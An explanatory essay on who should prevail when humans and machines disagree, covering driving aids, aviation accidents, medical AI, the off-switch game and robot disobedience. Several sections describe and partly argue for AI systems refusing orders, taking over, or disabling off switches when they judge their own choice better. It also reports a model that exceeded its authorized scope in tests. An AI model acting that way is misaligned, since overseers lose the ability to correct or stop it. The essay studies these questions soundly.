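# When a robot and a human disagree: who may override whom, and how to set rules for shared decisions

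## What it means for a human or a robot to override the other

People and machines now share many decisions. A pilot and an autopilot fly the same aircraft, a driver and an automatic braking system work the same brakes, and a doctor and diagnostic software read the same scan. Their decisions usually match. When they conflict, only one takes effect, and engineers, doctors and philosophers have proposed quite different rules for which it should be. These rules concern two kinds of machine. A robot senses, decides and acts physically, so a car that can brake or steer by itself counts as a robot. An advisory system, such as diagnostic software, recommends a decision but cannot carry it out.

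### A lane change

Suppose a driver begins to steer into the next lane of a motorway. She has not noticed a faster car coming up behind in that lane, but her car's sensors have detected it. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) uses this case to compare what her car might do next.

The mildest response is a warning, which the driver can ignore. Soft protection makes the steering wheel slightly stiffer than usual, but a driver who still thinks the lane change is right can push harder and complete it. Under hard protection, the car ignores her steering for a while, and she cannot change lanes however hard she pushes.

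To override another party is to make one's own decision take effect against that party's standing decision. A warning does not override the driver, but hard protection does. Soft protection is harder to classify because the driver can still push through it. If she does, she has overridden the car. If she eases off, she may have changed her mind rather than been overridden.

Takeover means that a machine acts in the human's place, or blocks the human's action, without being asked. Hard protection is the blocking kind. Inagaki and Sheridan also give an example of the other kind, in which the car ahead slows sharply, the distracted driver does not brake, and her car brakes for her. In earlier driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented accidents better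 than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. The simulated car made no errors about the road or the driver, so the experiments did not test how people would respond to a car that sometimes blocks them wrongly.

A robot can refuse only when it has been given an order. Suppose that the driver, instead of turning the wheel herself, tells an automated system to change lanes, and the car stays where it is. The car has refused, because it has declined to carry out the order and has done nothing else in its place. She can still change lanes by hand. In practice, this is often how refusal differs from takeover, but only where the human has another way to do the task. If only the robot can reach the valve that its operator wants closed, its refusal decides the matter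 as firmly as hard protection would.

A single design can combine refusal and takeover. In Schermerhorn and Scheutz's 2009 study *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, ten students each led a simulated robot, which they believed was real, on an imaginary planet. The student measured rocks and directed the robot to a spot with good reception, from which it had to transmit the results to a spacecraft within four minutes. In one condition the robot only followed commands. In the other, late in the run, it could reject a command to stop, apologize, give a reason and keep looking for a transmission spot. Rejecting the command was a refusal, and continuing the search was a takeover, because directing the search was the student's job. The robot rejected commands from nine of the ten students, but on average they rated it no more disobedient than the version that always obeyed. The study was small, and the robot's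 own plan always served the mission.

### Final authority at a given moment

Final authority is the power to make a decision that no one else in the team may set aside at that moment. A team member can have it without being at the controls. On an airliner, for example, the captain keeps the right to take over at any time while the co-pilot is flying.

Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, give a more exact account. An agent X has authority over a resource, such as a steering wheel, with respect to another agent Y, if X can control it to Y's detriment. They distinguish three grades:

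- access, where X can use the wheel;
- pre-emption, where X can take the wheel even while Y is using it;
- control guarantee, where Y cannot take the wheel back once X has it.

One party loses whatever authority the other gains. The override relation also has to name both parties, since a robot might be able to take the wheel from a trainee but not from the instructor.

In these terms, soft protection leaves the driver with pre-emption, because she can always push through. Hard protection gives the car a control guarantee for as long as the block lasts, and therefore final authority over that one movement. A design can also go wrong without giving either side too much power. If human and machine both have pre-emption and neither has a guarantee, each can keep taking control from the other, which Tessier and Dehais describe as inefficient or even dangerous. If both have only access, each must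 wait for the other to release control.

The same party need not always have final authority. The driver has it over the steering before the block and after it. Inagaki and Sheridan describe the interval as a temporary trading of authority from the human to the machine, and they use it to question a familiar principle of automation design, that "the human must have final authority over the automation". Using a probability model of the machine's errors, they argue that whether the principle is correct depends on the context.

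Schermerhorn and Scheutz gave the robot on the imaginary planet a goal of obeying commands, which had constant priority, and goals of finding a transmission spot and sending the data, which grew more urgent as time ran down. The student's command prevailed for the first two and a half minutes but might not in the last minute and a half. The question of whether the human or the robot has final authority is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which decision is at stake and when it is made.

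### Mistakes, malfunctions and disagreements

Whether an override does good depends a great deal on why the human and the machine reached different conclusions. In *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) sort conflicts between doctors and diagnostic software by their cause. A mistake is an error by the human, and a malfunction is an error by the machine. In a disagreement, neither has plainly erred and each has evidence for its conclusion. They also count cases in which both are wrong as disagreements. They illustrate these conflicts with a doctor who sees three patients and uses software as a second opinion on breast cancer.

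With the first patient, the doctor records wrong information about earlier cancer treatment and plans as if the patient had never had any. The software correctly refers to the earlier treatment, so the conflict comes from the doctor's mistake. With the second patient, the software reports very late-stage cancer with little chance of recovery. The patient has no complaints, and the doctor soon discovers that the software has misread the images, which is a malfunction. With the third patient, the doctor finds no cancer and the software finds it at an early stage. This is a disagreement, because the doctor can see how the software reached its result and is not certain enough to reject it outright.

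Kempt and colleagues say that when one side has erred, the other's judgment should be followed, but this is of limited help at the moment of decision. The malfunction came to light because the patient felt perfectly well despite a nearly hopeless diagnosis. Had she been ill, the doctor might have had two conflicting diagnoses and no quick way to tell a malfunction from a disagreement. Many conflicts can be correctly classified only afterwards, and a rule about who prevails has to work before then.

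One may also doubt that anyone can disagree with software at all, as Kempt and colleagues acknowledge. A diagnostic system detects patterns without knowing what they represent, so contradicting it may be no more a disagreement than contradicting a parrot. They reply that it depends on whether the doctor can understand how the system reached its result. If she can interpret the result as an assessment of the evidence, she can weigh it against her own view, and they call the disagreement meaningful. If she knows only that the machine's answer differs from hers, they call the disagreement merely perceived and class it with mistakes and malfunctions. Part of their concern is that such opaque conflicts shift the burden of proof to the doctor.

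The same causes lead drivers and cars to disagree. A driver who has not seen the faster car is making a mistake. A car whose sensors detect a vehicle in an empty lane is malfunctioning, and if it blocks her for that reason, it makes a wrong intervention, which is a takeover or warning when the human was right. But a practised driver may see the faster car and judge the gap wide enough, while the software applies a more cautious threshold. Inagaki and Sheridan think it is almost impossible to find one threshold that suits all drivers, because drivers differ in skill and in how they perceive risk.

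### Facts and aims

Whether this driver has the skill to clear the gap is a question of fact, but how much risk is worth taking to arrive a minute earlier is a question about aims, which better sensors will not settle.

Medicine has the clearest cases. When a doctor and a program disagree about whether a patient has a tumour, further tests may well show who was right, and it makes sense to ask whether doctors or software get such questions right more often. But two people can agree on every figure in a prognosis and still disagree about whether longer life is worth more pain. An excellent record at spotting tumours gives neither a doctor nor a program any special standing on that choice. Kempt and colleagues observe that people cannot resolve questions of taste by exchanging reasons. A choice between pain and length of life is weightier than a matter of taste, and a patient can usually give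 reasons for it, but those reasons come from what she cares about, which a scan cannot show.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025), a paper on how people can keep meaningful control of AI systems, makes a related distinction between the power to define goals, such as diagnostic precision or impartiality in court rulings, and final authority over crucial choices. It assigns both to humans, but a human could in principle hold one without the other. For example, a patient might set the aim and let software choose the treatment that best serves it.

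Real decisions often combine facts and aims. A recommendation to operate depends on an estimate of what surgery will achieve and on how survival is weighed against suffering, and readers of the recommendation may not be able to see that weighting. When someone objects, it helps to find out whether they dispute the estimate or the weighting. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a paper about machines that depart from instructions for good reason, gives an example in which the human and the robot share an aim. A person asks a guide robot to take the next turn. The turn is safe, but it leads to a crossing that this person cannot safely navigate, so the robot proposes another route. Both routes lead to the same destination, so telling the person about the crossing will probably end the dispute, unless they already knew about it and had decided to take the risk.

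### Scales of automation

Engineers have long used scales to classify how humans and machines share control. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten levels range from the human doing all the work to the computer doing all of it, and others have since proposed further scales. A designer can use such a scale to see who does what at each level. The question of who prevails in a disagreement hardly comes up at the two ends, because only one party acts. But most shared decisions fall in the middle, where dividing the tasks often doesn't settle that question.

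Tessier and Dehais criticize these scales because roles cannot change within a level, a handful of levels cannot match the variety of situations on a mission, and there are no rules for when to switch levels. The lack of switching rules matters most for overrides. A driver and a car may each have a clear role until the car ahead slows down, and the conflict is then about whether those roles should change.

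Later designs address who may change the level of autonomy. Under adaptive autonomy, only the machine can, so an operator who thinks it is behaving wrongly cannot take over whenever she wants. Under adjustable autonomy, only the human can, and performance suffers if she reacts slowly or wrongly. Under mixed initiative, both can. Tessier and Dehais think this is the most promising approach, but they point to one such model that can detect inconsistent decisions between human and machine, but whose designers don't say which has priority.

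In flight-simulator experiments that Tessier and Dehais cite, a conflict with the mission management system absorbed nearly all of the operators' attention, so they missed visual and auditory alarms. An operator in that state is poorly placed to work out who should prevail, which is a good reason to decide it beforehand.

### Six answers

The proposals for deciding it come down to six, which one can combine.

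- The human always has the last word, so that when a physician disputes a diagnosis, to use the example in *Human-controllable AI*, the physician's correction must take effect.
- A robot may refuse an order, for instance one that would lead to harm.
- A robot may take over in an emergency, when the human acts wrongly or too late.
- Whoever is more often right decides, under a deferral rule that gives each case to the party with the better prospect of getting it right.
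- The affected person decides, meaning the one who bears the result, who in medicine is the patient.
- A third party decides, either as an arbiter when the first two disagree or after a challenge, which is a request by someone entitled to make it for a review of the decision under fixed rules.

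## The view that the human should always have the last word

*Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) traces this view to two of its best-known defenders, David Woods and Charles Billings, who studied how pilots and other operators work with automation. They argued for human-centred automation, in which machines may do much of the work but a human stays in command.

### Command in the cockpit

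*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) proposed guidelines for airliners when computers could already do nearly all the continuous work of controlling a flight. Billings still thought it axiomatic that the pilot must be in command, partly because the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for safety. He also thought that people, unlike computers, can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and use analogy when experience does not cover a problem.

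Billings argued that a pilot needs more than authority to be in command. She must also be involved in the flight, which requires knowing what is happening. She must therefore be able to monitor the automation, and it must behave predictably so that she can notice when it goes wrong. Inagaki describes a case from 1985, when an engine failed on a Boeing 747 at 41,000 feet near San Francisco. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, while the pilots concentrated on their falling airspeed. The captain had the authority to take over at any time, but he did not know that the autopilot was keeping the aircraft from rolling. When he finally disconnected it, the aircraft rolled and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet.

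Billings also wanted machines to monitor pilots and warn them of errors, but not to become "insubordinate". He objected to engine controllers that cut an engine to idle when they detected it turning too fast, whether or not the other engines were working. He preferred soft limits, which pilots can override, to hard ones, because pilots had sometimes saved an aircraft by exceeding its normal limits. But even he allowed designers to impose hard limits if they had truly compelling reasons.

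Many clinicians want a similar arrangement. Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, interviewed 20 British health professionals about software for choosing treatments for patients with several long-term conditions. They were hopeful about it, but wanted to see the reasons for its recommendations so that an experienced clinician could make the final decision. Eighteen of them had little or no experience of AI in health care, so the study is better evidence of what clinicians will accept than of what works.

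### The driver's duty of control

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, required every moving vehicle to have a driver who was always in a position to control it (Smith 2020, *New Technologies and Old Treaties*). On a strict reading, the driver must be a human who can steer, brake and accelerate, but Smith notes that officials and lawyers have read the requirement in at least two other ways.

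States have since loosened the rule. An amendment that took effect in March 2016 allowed systems that take over driving tasks if they met United Nations vehicle regulations or the driver could override them or switch them off, according to International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving*. A system that met the regulations therefore did not also have to give the driver an override.

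A later amendment dealt with cars that drive themselves. UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) sets out a new Article 34bis, under which a vehicle counts as having a driver while an automated driving system is in use. The system must comply with technical regulations and the national law on its operation, and the article applies only in countries where such rules are in force. The Convention's text on Overheid.nl (2022), the Dutch government's website, now defines an automated driving system as one that carries out all the real-time work of driving on a sustained basis. The new article does not cover systems that only assist a driver.

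In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for self-driving cars. UN News (2026) reported that the cars must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and must record safety data so that others can check what happened. UN News expected the regulation to take effect within about a month, but a UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027.

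According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), an article by the road-safety campaign group ETSC, a UN working party endorsed rules in January under which a car no longer needs the driver's explicit confirmation to start overtaking, though the driver still supervises.

These changes have moved human control from the driver to the bodies that write and enforce the regulations. That is compatible with the view that humans should decide what cars may do, but not with the view that the person in the car should always be able to overrule it.

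### The overseer in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
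- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The organization that uses the system must give the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, at least two such people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

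The last two abilities on the list give the overseer the final say, and the others help her use it well. Like Billings, the legislators saw that someone who does not understand a machine can't usefully overrule it. But the article does not require the overseer to look at every output or to judge it correctly.

These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has moved the start date for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Cars and aircraft mostly fall outside Article 14 because the EU regulates them under separate laws.

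### Failures that designers did not foresee

One argument for human authority is that designers cannot foresee everything that may happen over a machine's working life. They have to decide in advance how it will respond, so sooner or later its programming will not fit the circumstances, and the machine may be unable to detect this. A person on the spot may notice the problem and improvise, but her decision helps only if it takes effect, so she must be able to override the machine.

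Inagaki cites a description of operators as "completing the system design" by handling what the designers missed. Billings points to the United Airlines DC-10 that crashed at Sioux City in 1989 after an engine failure destroyed all the hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and more than half of the people on board survived.

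In 1991 Billings thought computers could respond well to new situations only in narrow, well-understood fields. They have improved a great deal since then, but the argument still holds as long as they sometimes fail in ways their designers didn't foresee, and a human is then more likely to find a solution.

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents support the argument, though not in a simple way. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft had a control function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS wrongly took over and pushed the nose down when the angle was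 normal.

According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), the Lion Air pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but it started again five seconds after they released the switches. This happened more than twenty times. Pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The day before, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, cut the electric power to the stabilizer and reached their destination.

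Ethiopia's investigators reported that the Ethiopian pilots also cut power to the electric trim. But by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the stabilizer. Electric trim later came back on, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause one, or the other alarms that failure would set off. Boeing had counted on pilots to recognize the problem and correct it, and had misjudged how it would appear from the cockpit. The Board later maintained, in comments on Ethiopia's final report, that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the existing procedures. Even if that is right, the pilots'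 power to override MCAS depended on their quickly working out which of several alarms mattered.

Regulators responded by making the override easier. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2020 review of the aircraft describes a redesigned MCAS that compares two sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. It can move the stabilizer only as far as pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

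A 1994 crash at Nagoya shows how a human's own mistake can make an override hard to use. According to Inagaki, the pilot of an Airbus accidentally instructed the computer to abandon the landing and climb. He then tried to descend, but under pressure he did not follow the procedure for cancelling the instruction, which would have let him override the computer. The computer treated his push on the controls as a disturbance and worked harder against it, until the aircraft stalled and crashed.

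### Correcting a machine with the wrong aim

A machine may have been given the wrong aim even if it meets no surprises. Its designers cannot write down everything that people care about, so it may pursue a faulty aim while working exactly as they built it. Checking its own plan won't reveal the fault, because it checks the plan against that same aim, so someone else must be able to stop it. If the machine may ignore any correction it calculates to be mistaken, it will ignore the ones it most needs, because it judges them by the same faulty aim.

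*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to study whether one can build a machine that has reason to accept correction. In the model, a robot aims to do whatever is best for a human but is uncertain how good a proposed action would be for her. It can act at once, bypassing her oversight; switch itself off, which has a value of zero; or tell her what it proposes and wait, so that she can let it proceed or switch it off.

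Suppose the human always knows what is good for her and chooses accordingly. She will let the robot proceed if the action is worth taking and switch it off if the action is harmful. Either choice serves the robot's goal of doing what is good for her, so it never does better by disabling the switch. If the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, waiting for her decision is strictly better than its other choices, because her decision gives it information about what she wants.

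This reasoning requires the human's decision to be related to the value of the action. A robot learns nothing from random interruptions, so it has no reason to allow them. A robot that is certain of the action's value also has no reason to wait for the human's decision, unless the human is perfectly rational.

For humans who make mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the robot's incentive to wait, written Δ, on the assumption that its beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution:

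Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here μ is the value that the robot expects the action to have, and σ², the variance of its beliefs, measures its uncertainty. E[π′] measures how much more likely the human is, on average, to permit an action as its value rises. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is therefore what an uncertain robot gains from a sensible human, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. The robot should wait when Δ is positive.

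### An invented example

A simpler case, with invented numbers, shows how much the human's error rate matters. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the robot does not know which. The human can usually tell, but she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad.

| Who decides | Result if the action is good | Result if the action is bad | Expected value |
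|---|---|---|---|
| The robot simply acts | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| The robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A faultless human decides | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| A human who errs with probability e decides | 10(1 − e) on average | −10e on average | 6 − 10e |

Deferring to the human beats acting when 6 − 10e is greater than 2, so the human's error rate e must be below 0.4. This threshold equals the probability that the robot would be wrong to act, and it changes with that probability. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 9 and deferring 9.5 − 10e, so the human would have to err less than 5% of the time for deferring to be better.

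The stakes also matter, because a fallible human's veto is most valuable where a mistake would do serious harm. Suppose the robot is still 95% sure its action is good, but a bad action would now lose 100 instead of 10. Acting then has an expected value of 4.5, and deferring to a human with error rate e has an expected value of 9.5 − 14.5e, so deferring is better if the human errs less than about a third of the time.

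In this model, whether a well-designed robot would defer to the human depends on which of them is more likely to be wrong, so the model does not show that the human should always prevail. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has enough information about what it is supposed to do, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

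Defenders of human authority can answer that the robot bases this calculation on its own beliefs, which may be wrong. In the original example, the action has a 0.6 chance of being good. If the human errs 20% of the time, deferring is actually worth 4 and acting only 2. But a robot that is wrongly 95% sure the action is good will value acting at 9 and deferring at 7.5, so it will bypass her. A robot that defers only when it calculates that deferring is better is therefore least likely to defer when it is overconfident. This is a good reason to give humans some overrides that the robot cannot disable.

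Later work supports the concern about certainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that a robot has less incentive to let itself be switched off if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows that she is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is therefore necessary in such cases, but it may not be enough.

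Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with less confidence than its evidence supports is less useful, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible. The model is also limited to a single decision, in which the robot can learn what the human wants only from her. If it had another source of information, it might disable its off switch, learn what it could from that source and then decide for itself.

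Another assumption of the model is that switching off does no harm, which is often untrue of physical machines. A car that shuts down in the fast lane may kill someone. Article 14 therefore requires a halt "in a safe state". Sometimes the machine cannot reach such a state, and then the human who stops it must be ready to do its job.

### How AI developers rank instructions

Makers of AI models have to decide which instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own root rules first, then system instructions, then those of the developer who builds a product with the model, and then those of the user. Guidelines, which are defaults that users and developers can change, rank last. The model should decline an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one, so a user cannot cancel a developer's restriction,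 and neither can cancel a root rule. The Spec also says that models should not adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

Under Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should generally trust Anthropic more than the businesses that use Claude, and those businesses more than individual users, though this is not a strict order. Claude may refuse to take part in something it judges seriously wrong, even if Anthropic asks it to. But it should not use deception or sabotage to resist people with legitimate authority who want to stop or retrain it. Anthropic's reason, which is close to the argument for correction above, is that training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without knowing it.

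Both companies thus allow a model to decline an order to act in some cases, but say it should not resist an order to stop from someone entitled to give it. Under both documents, the last word belongs, within limits, to a ranked group of people with the company at the top, not to whichever human happens to be using the model.

Both documents describe how models should behave, but models may not behave that way. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a new model that, in internal tests, did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

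### Humans who are slow, absent or wrong

The main objection to always giving humans the last word is that they sometimes cannot use it well. Inagaki notes that an airline pilot may get a warning 20 to 30 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground, while a driver may get one only a few seconds before a crash. The pilot has also had thorough and continual training, which the driver probably lacks. A robotaxi may have nobody in the driver's seat.

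Humans with time and training also make mistakes. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 lost track of their position while descending towards Cali in Colombia. When the ground-proximity warning sounded, the pilot correctly pulled up and applied full thrust, but he forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that he had extended earlier to slow the aircraft. The computer did not retract them without a command, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

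Inagaki thinks the crash could have been avoided if the computer had retracted the speed brakes automatically. He argues that it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes at the same time, so retracting the brakes would have served the pilot's latest intention. He proposes that a machine may take life-saving action without an order if the operator has approved it beforehand. A defender of human authority can accept this and say that humans still make the decision, but make it earlier, when they have time to think.

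This reply is good, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from unforeseen situations. If designers cannot anticipate everything, they cannot anticipate every case in which an exception will do harm. MCAS, for example, was an automatic action that people had approved in advance. The reply works best for narrow exceptions like the one at Cali, where two settings plainly contradict each other and the automatic action is easy to reverse, and less well when the machine must infer from a single sensor that the human is in trouble.

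Inagaki has in mind approval by the operator who will be at the controls, so a driver who has never read her car's manual has not approved its emergency functions in that sense, even if a regulator has. While an approved exception applies, the machine may well have final authority. Someone who accepts such exceptions still believes that humans should make the rules, but no longer believes that a human should win every disagreement.

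## The view that a robot may refuse an order

A blind woman at a pedestrian crossing tells her guide dog to go forward, but the dog stays where it is because a driver is about to run the red light. Dog trainers call this intelligent disobedience. They teach a guide dog to obey its handler unless a command would put the handler in danger. *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) proposed building a robot that could do the dog's job, as a way of finding out what robot assistants in general would need.

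A guide dog refuses to go forward because it can see a car that its handler cannot, not because it knows better than she does where she should go. Its refusal leaves her other choices open, since she is still on the pavement and can wait, ask a passer-by or take another street. Someone who objects to a machine taking control from a person can therefore still accept one that refuses to move.

### Conditions for accepting an order

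Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, listed five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it. Suppose someone on a hospital ward asks a nursing robot to bring a patient a glass of water. The order could fail any of the five:

- Knowledge: nobody has programmed the robot to fill a glass.
- Capacity: the robot has the program, but its gripper is broken.
- Timing: another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest, and the robot has to help him first.
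- Social role: the request comes from a visitor, and the robot takes orders only from staff and patients.
- Permissibility: the patient is about to have an operation and must not drink.

The cardiac arrest example comes from *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026), which collects ten cases in which a machine might refuse an order.

Few people mind when a robot refuses a task it cannot do, but refusals on grounds of role or permissibility cause unease. Briggs, Williams and colleagues defend such refusals in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* by imagining robots that never refuse on these grounds. In one case, a stranger in the street says "Please follow me", and the robot goes with him. In another, a builder asks for one more plank, and the robot rips it from the neighbour's fence.

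Briggs and Scheutz combined the last two conditions in a logical rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot α adopts the action φ as a goal if it has an obligation to do φ and no permission to leave φ undone. Obligations come from roles, so a supervisor's wishes oblige the robot, except for some goals that only an administrator can set. For safety, the robot may leave φ undone if φ might harm anyone, including the robot itself. In practice, the robot refuses whenever it has this permission, because it does not adopt goals that the rule fails to support.

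In a demonstration of the rule, a Nao, a small humanoid robot, stood at the edge of a raised surface. When a person told it to walk forward, it replied that there was no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and it objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and at the next command it walked. This was a proof of concept, with a hand-written rule for that one danger.

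### From the order to the plan behind it

An order can be harmless in itself and still lead to trouble. For this reason Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, describe a process that looks beyond the order. The robot goes through five steps:

1. It starts from standing goals, such as keeping its handler safe.
2. It works out what the handler wants at the moment.
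3. It infers the plan by which she means to get it.
4. It checks whether that plan is consistent with the standing goals and with what she wants.
5. If it finds a conflict, it mediates. It can propose another plan, ask a question or, if necessary, override the command.

In the earlier example, a guide robot's handler asks it to take a safe turn that leads to a dangerous crossing. If the robot considers only the turn, it has no reason to object. The conflict appears at the fourth step because the robot inferred the rest of her route at the third.

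The third step is also where the robot is most likely to go wrong. The handler may be going to a shop just before the crossing, in which case there is no conflict. The robot could settle this by asking, whereas refusing because of a bad guess would leave her stranded. Sometimes the robot only needs to delay. *R-HTN* (2026), a paper on planning software, describes agents that change a plan to avoid breaking a rule but still try to do what the user intended, and compares them to a dog that waits until it is safe to cross.

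Mirsky and Stone limit intelligent disobedience to refusals that serve the handler. They contrast it with a broader category, "AI rebel agents", which includes machines that disobey for purposes of their own. A robot that detours to refuel so that it can keep working for the handler is a borderline case, but one that works against the handler is clearly outside intelligent disobedience.

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky sorts disobedience by how much autonomy a machine has. Each level has its own kind of disobedience:

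| Level of autonomy | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|
| 0: none | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor, which only looks like disobedience |
| 1: support | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
| 2: occasional | A robotic vacuum refuses to go on cleaning because a small animal is in its path |
| 3: limited | A surgical robot pauses a human operator's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
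| 4: full, under constraints | A warehouse robot goes through a restricted safety zone in an emergency |
| 5: full | A system that runs a farm switches to a type of plant outside its original mission |

A guide dog is at level 2 when it refuses to cross and at level 3 when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle, because it then briefly controls where they both go. The scale does not separate refusals, like the first act, from takeovers, like the second. A takeover can occur even at level 1, where the grammar checker reverses a choice the user has just made, although Mirsky's description of that level leaves the user to decide which corrections to accept.

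Mirsky also proposes three limits on disobedient machines, at least at first. The machine and its human teammates should fully share their aims, so she would start with guide robots and leave law enforcement for later. Designers should clearly define the boundaries within which the machine may act on its own, and should first study it in controlled settings where they can fully understand how it decides. Human designers should also keep ultimate control, for example by setting the threshold at which a surgical robot acts by itself in an emergency.

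The last limit protects the designers' authority rather than the user's, so a user may still be unable to override a refusal. Shared aims are the hardest to guarantee. Because a robot's aim may be faulty, it should obey an order to stop when it can do so safely, even if it may refuse orders to act.

### What a robot gains by disobeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what an owner loses if her robot is perfectly obedient. In the paper's model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot chooses whether to obey. Both want the same outcome. The human knows how much she values each feature of an action, such as its speed or its cost, and the robot does not. The robot can reduce its uncertainty about what she wants by learning from her orders, whereas the off-switch game took that uncertainty as given.

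Two quantities describe the robot's behaviour. Its obedience, O, is the probability that it follows the order. Its autonomy advantage, Δ, is the extra reward that it can expect from its own choice compared with following the order:

O = P(robot's action = human's order)

Δ = E[reward from robot's action − reward from human's order]

Whenever the robot obeys, the difference between the two rewards is zero, so the robot can have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

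A robot can serve the human better than she serves herself, even though she knows what she wants and it has to guess. This is possible because her mistakes vary from order to order but her preferences stay the same. Milli and colleagues assume that she is "noisily rational", meaning she usually gives good orders but sometimes gives worse ones. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value and β measures how erratic she is. After many orders, the robot can distinguish her preferences from her mistakes and recognize an order that does not fit those preferences.

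If the robot's model of the human is correct, its best strategy does at least as well on average as obedience, because obeying is always one of its options. If the human never makes mistakes, the best robot always obeys. If she does make mistakes, the robot learns over time to follow her orders only when they call for the best available action. An erratic human has more to gain from such a robot in the long run, but the robot takes longer to learn from her because her orders are less reliable evidence.

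This example uses invented numbers to apply these definitions to a robot that can only obey or refuse. The robot receives 100 orders. Obeying is worth +10 for each of 80 orders and −10 for each of the other 20, which are mistakes. Refusing an order is worth 0.

| Robot | Harmful orders refused | Good orders refused | Obedience | Average value per order | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
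| Obeys every order | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Refuses without error | 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 8.0 | +2.0 |
| Has a good model of the human | 15 | 4 | 0.81 | 7.1 | +1.1 |
| Has a poor model of the human | 5 | 15 | 0.80 | 5.0 | −1.0 |

The last three robots disobey about equally often, yet one is worse than a robot that always obeys. How often a robot refuses is therefore a poor guide to whether its refusals help.

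In the model of Milli and colleagues, a disobedient robot can choose a different action instead of only refusing. Part of the advantage they find therefore comes from the robot, in effect, taking over. A robot that may only refuse gains less, because it avoids the bad result of a mistaken order but does not produce the good result the human wanted.

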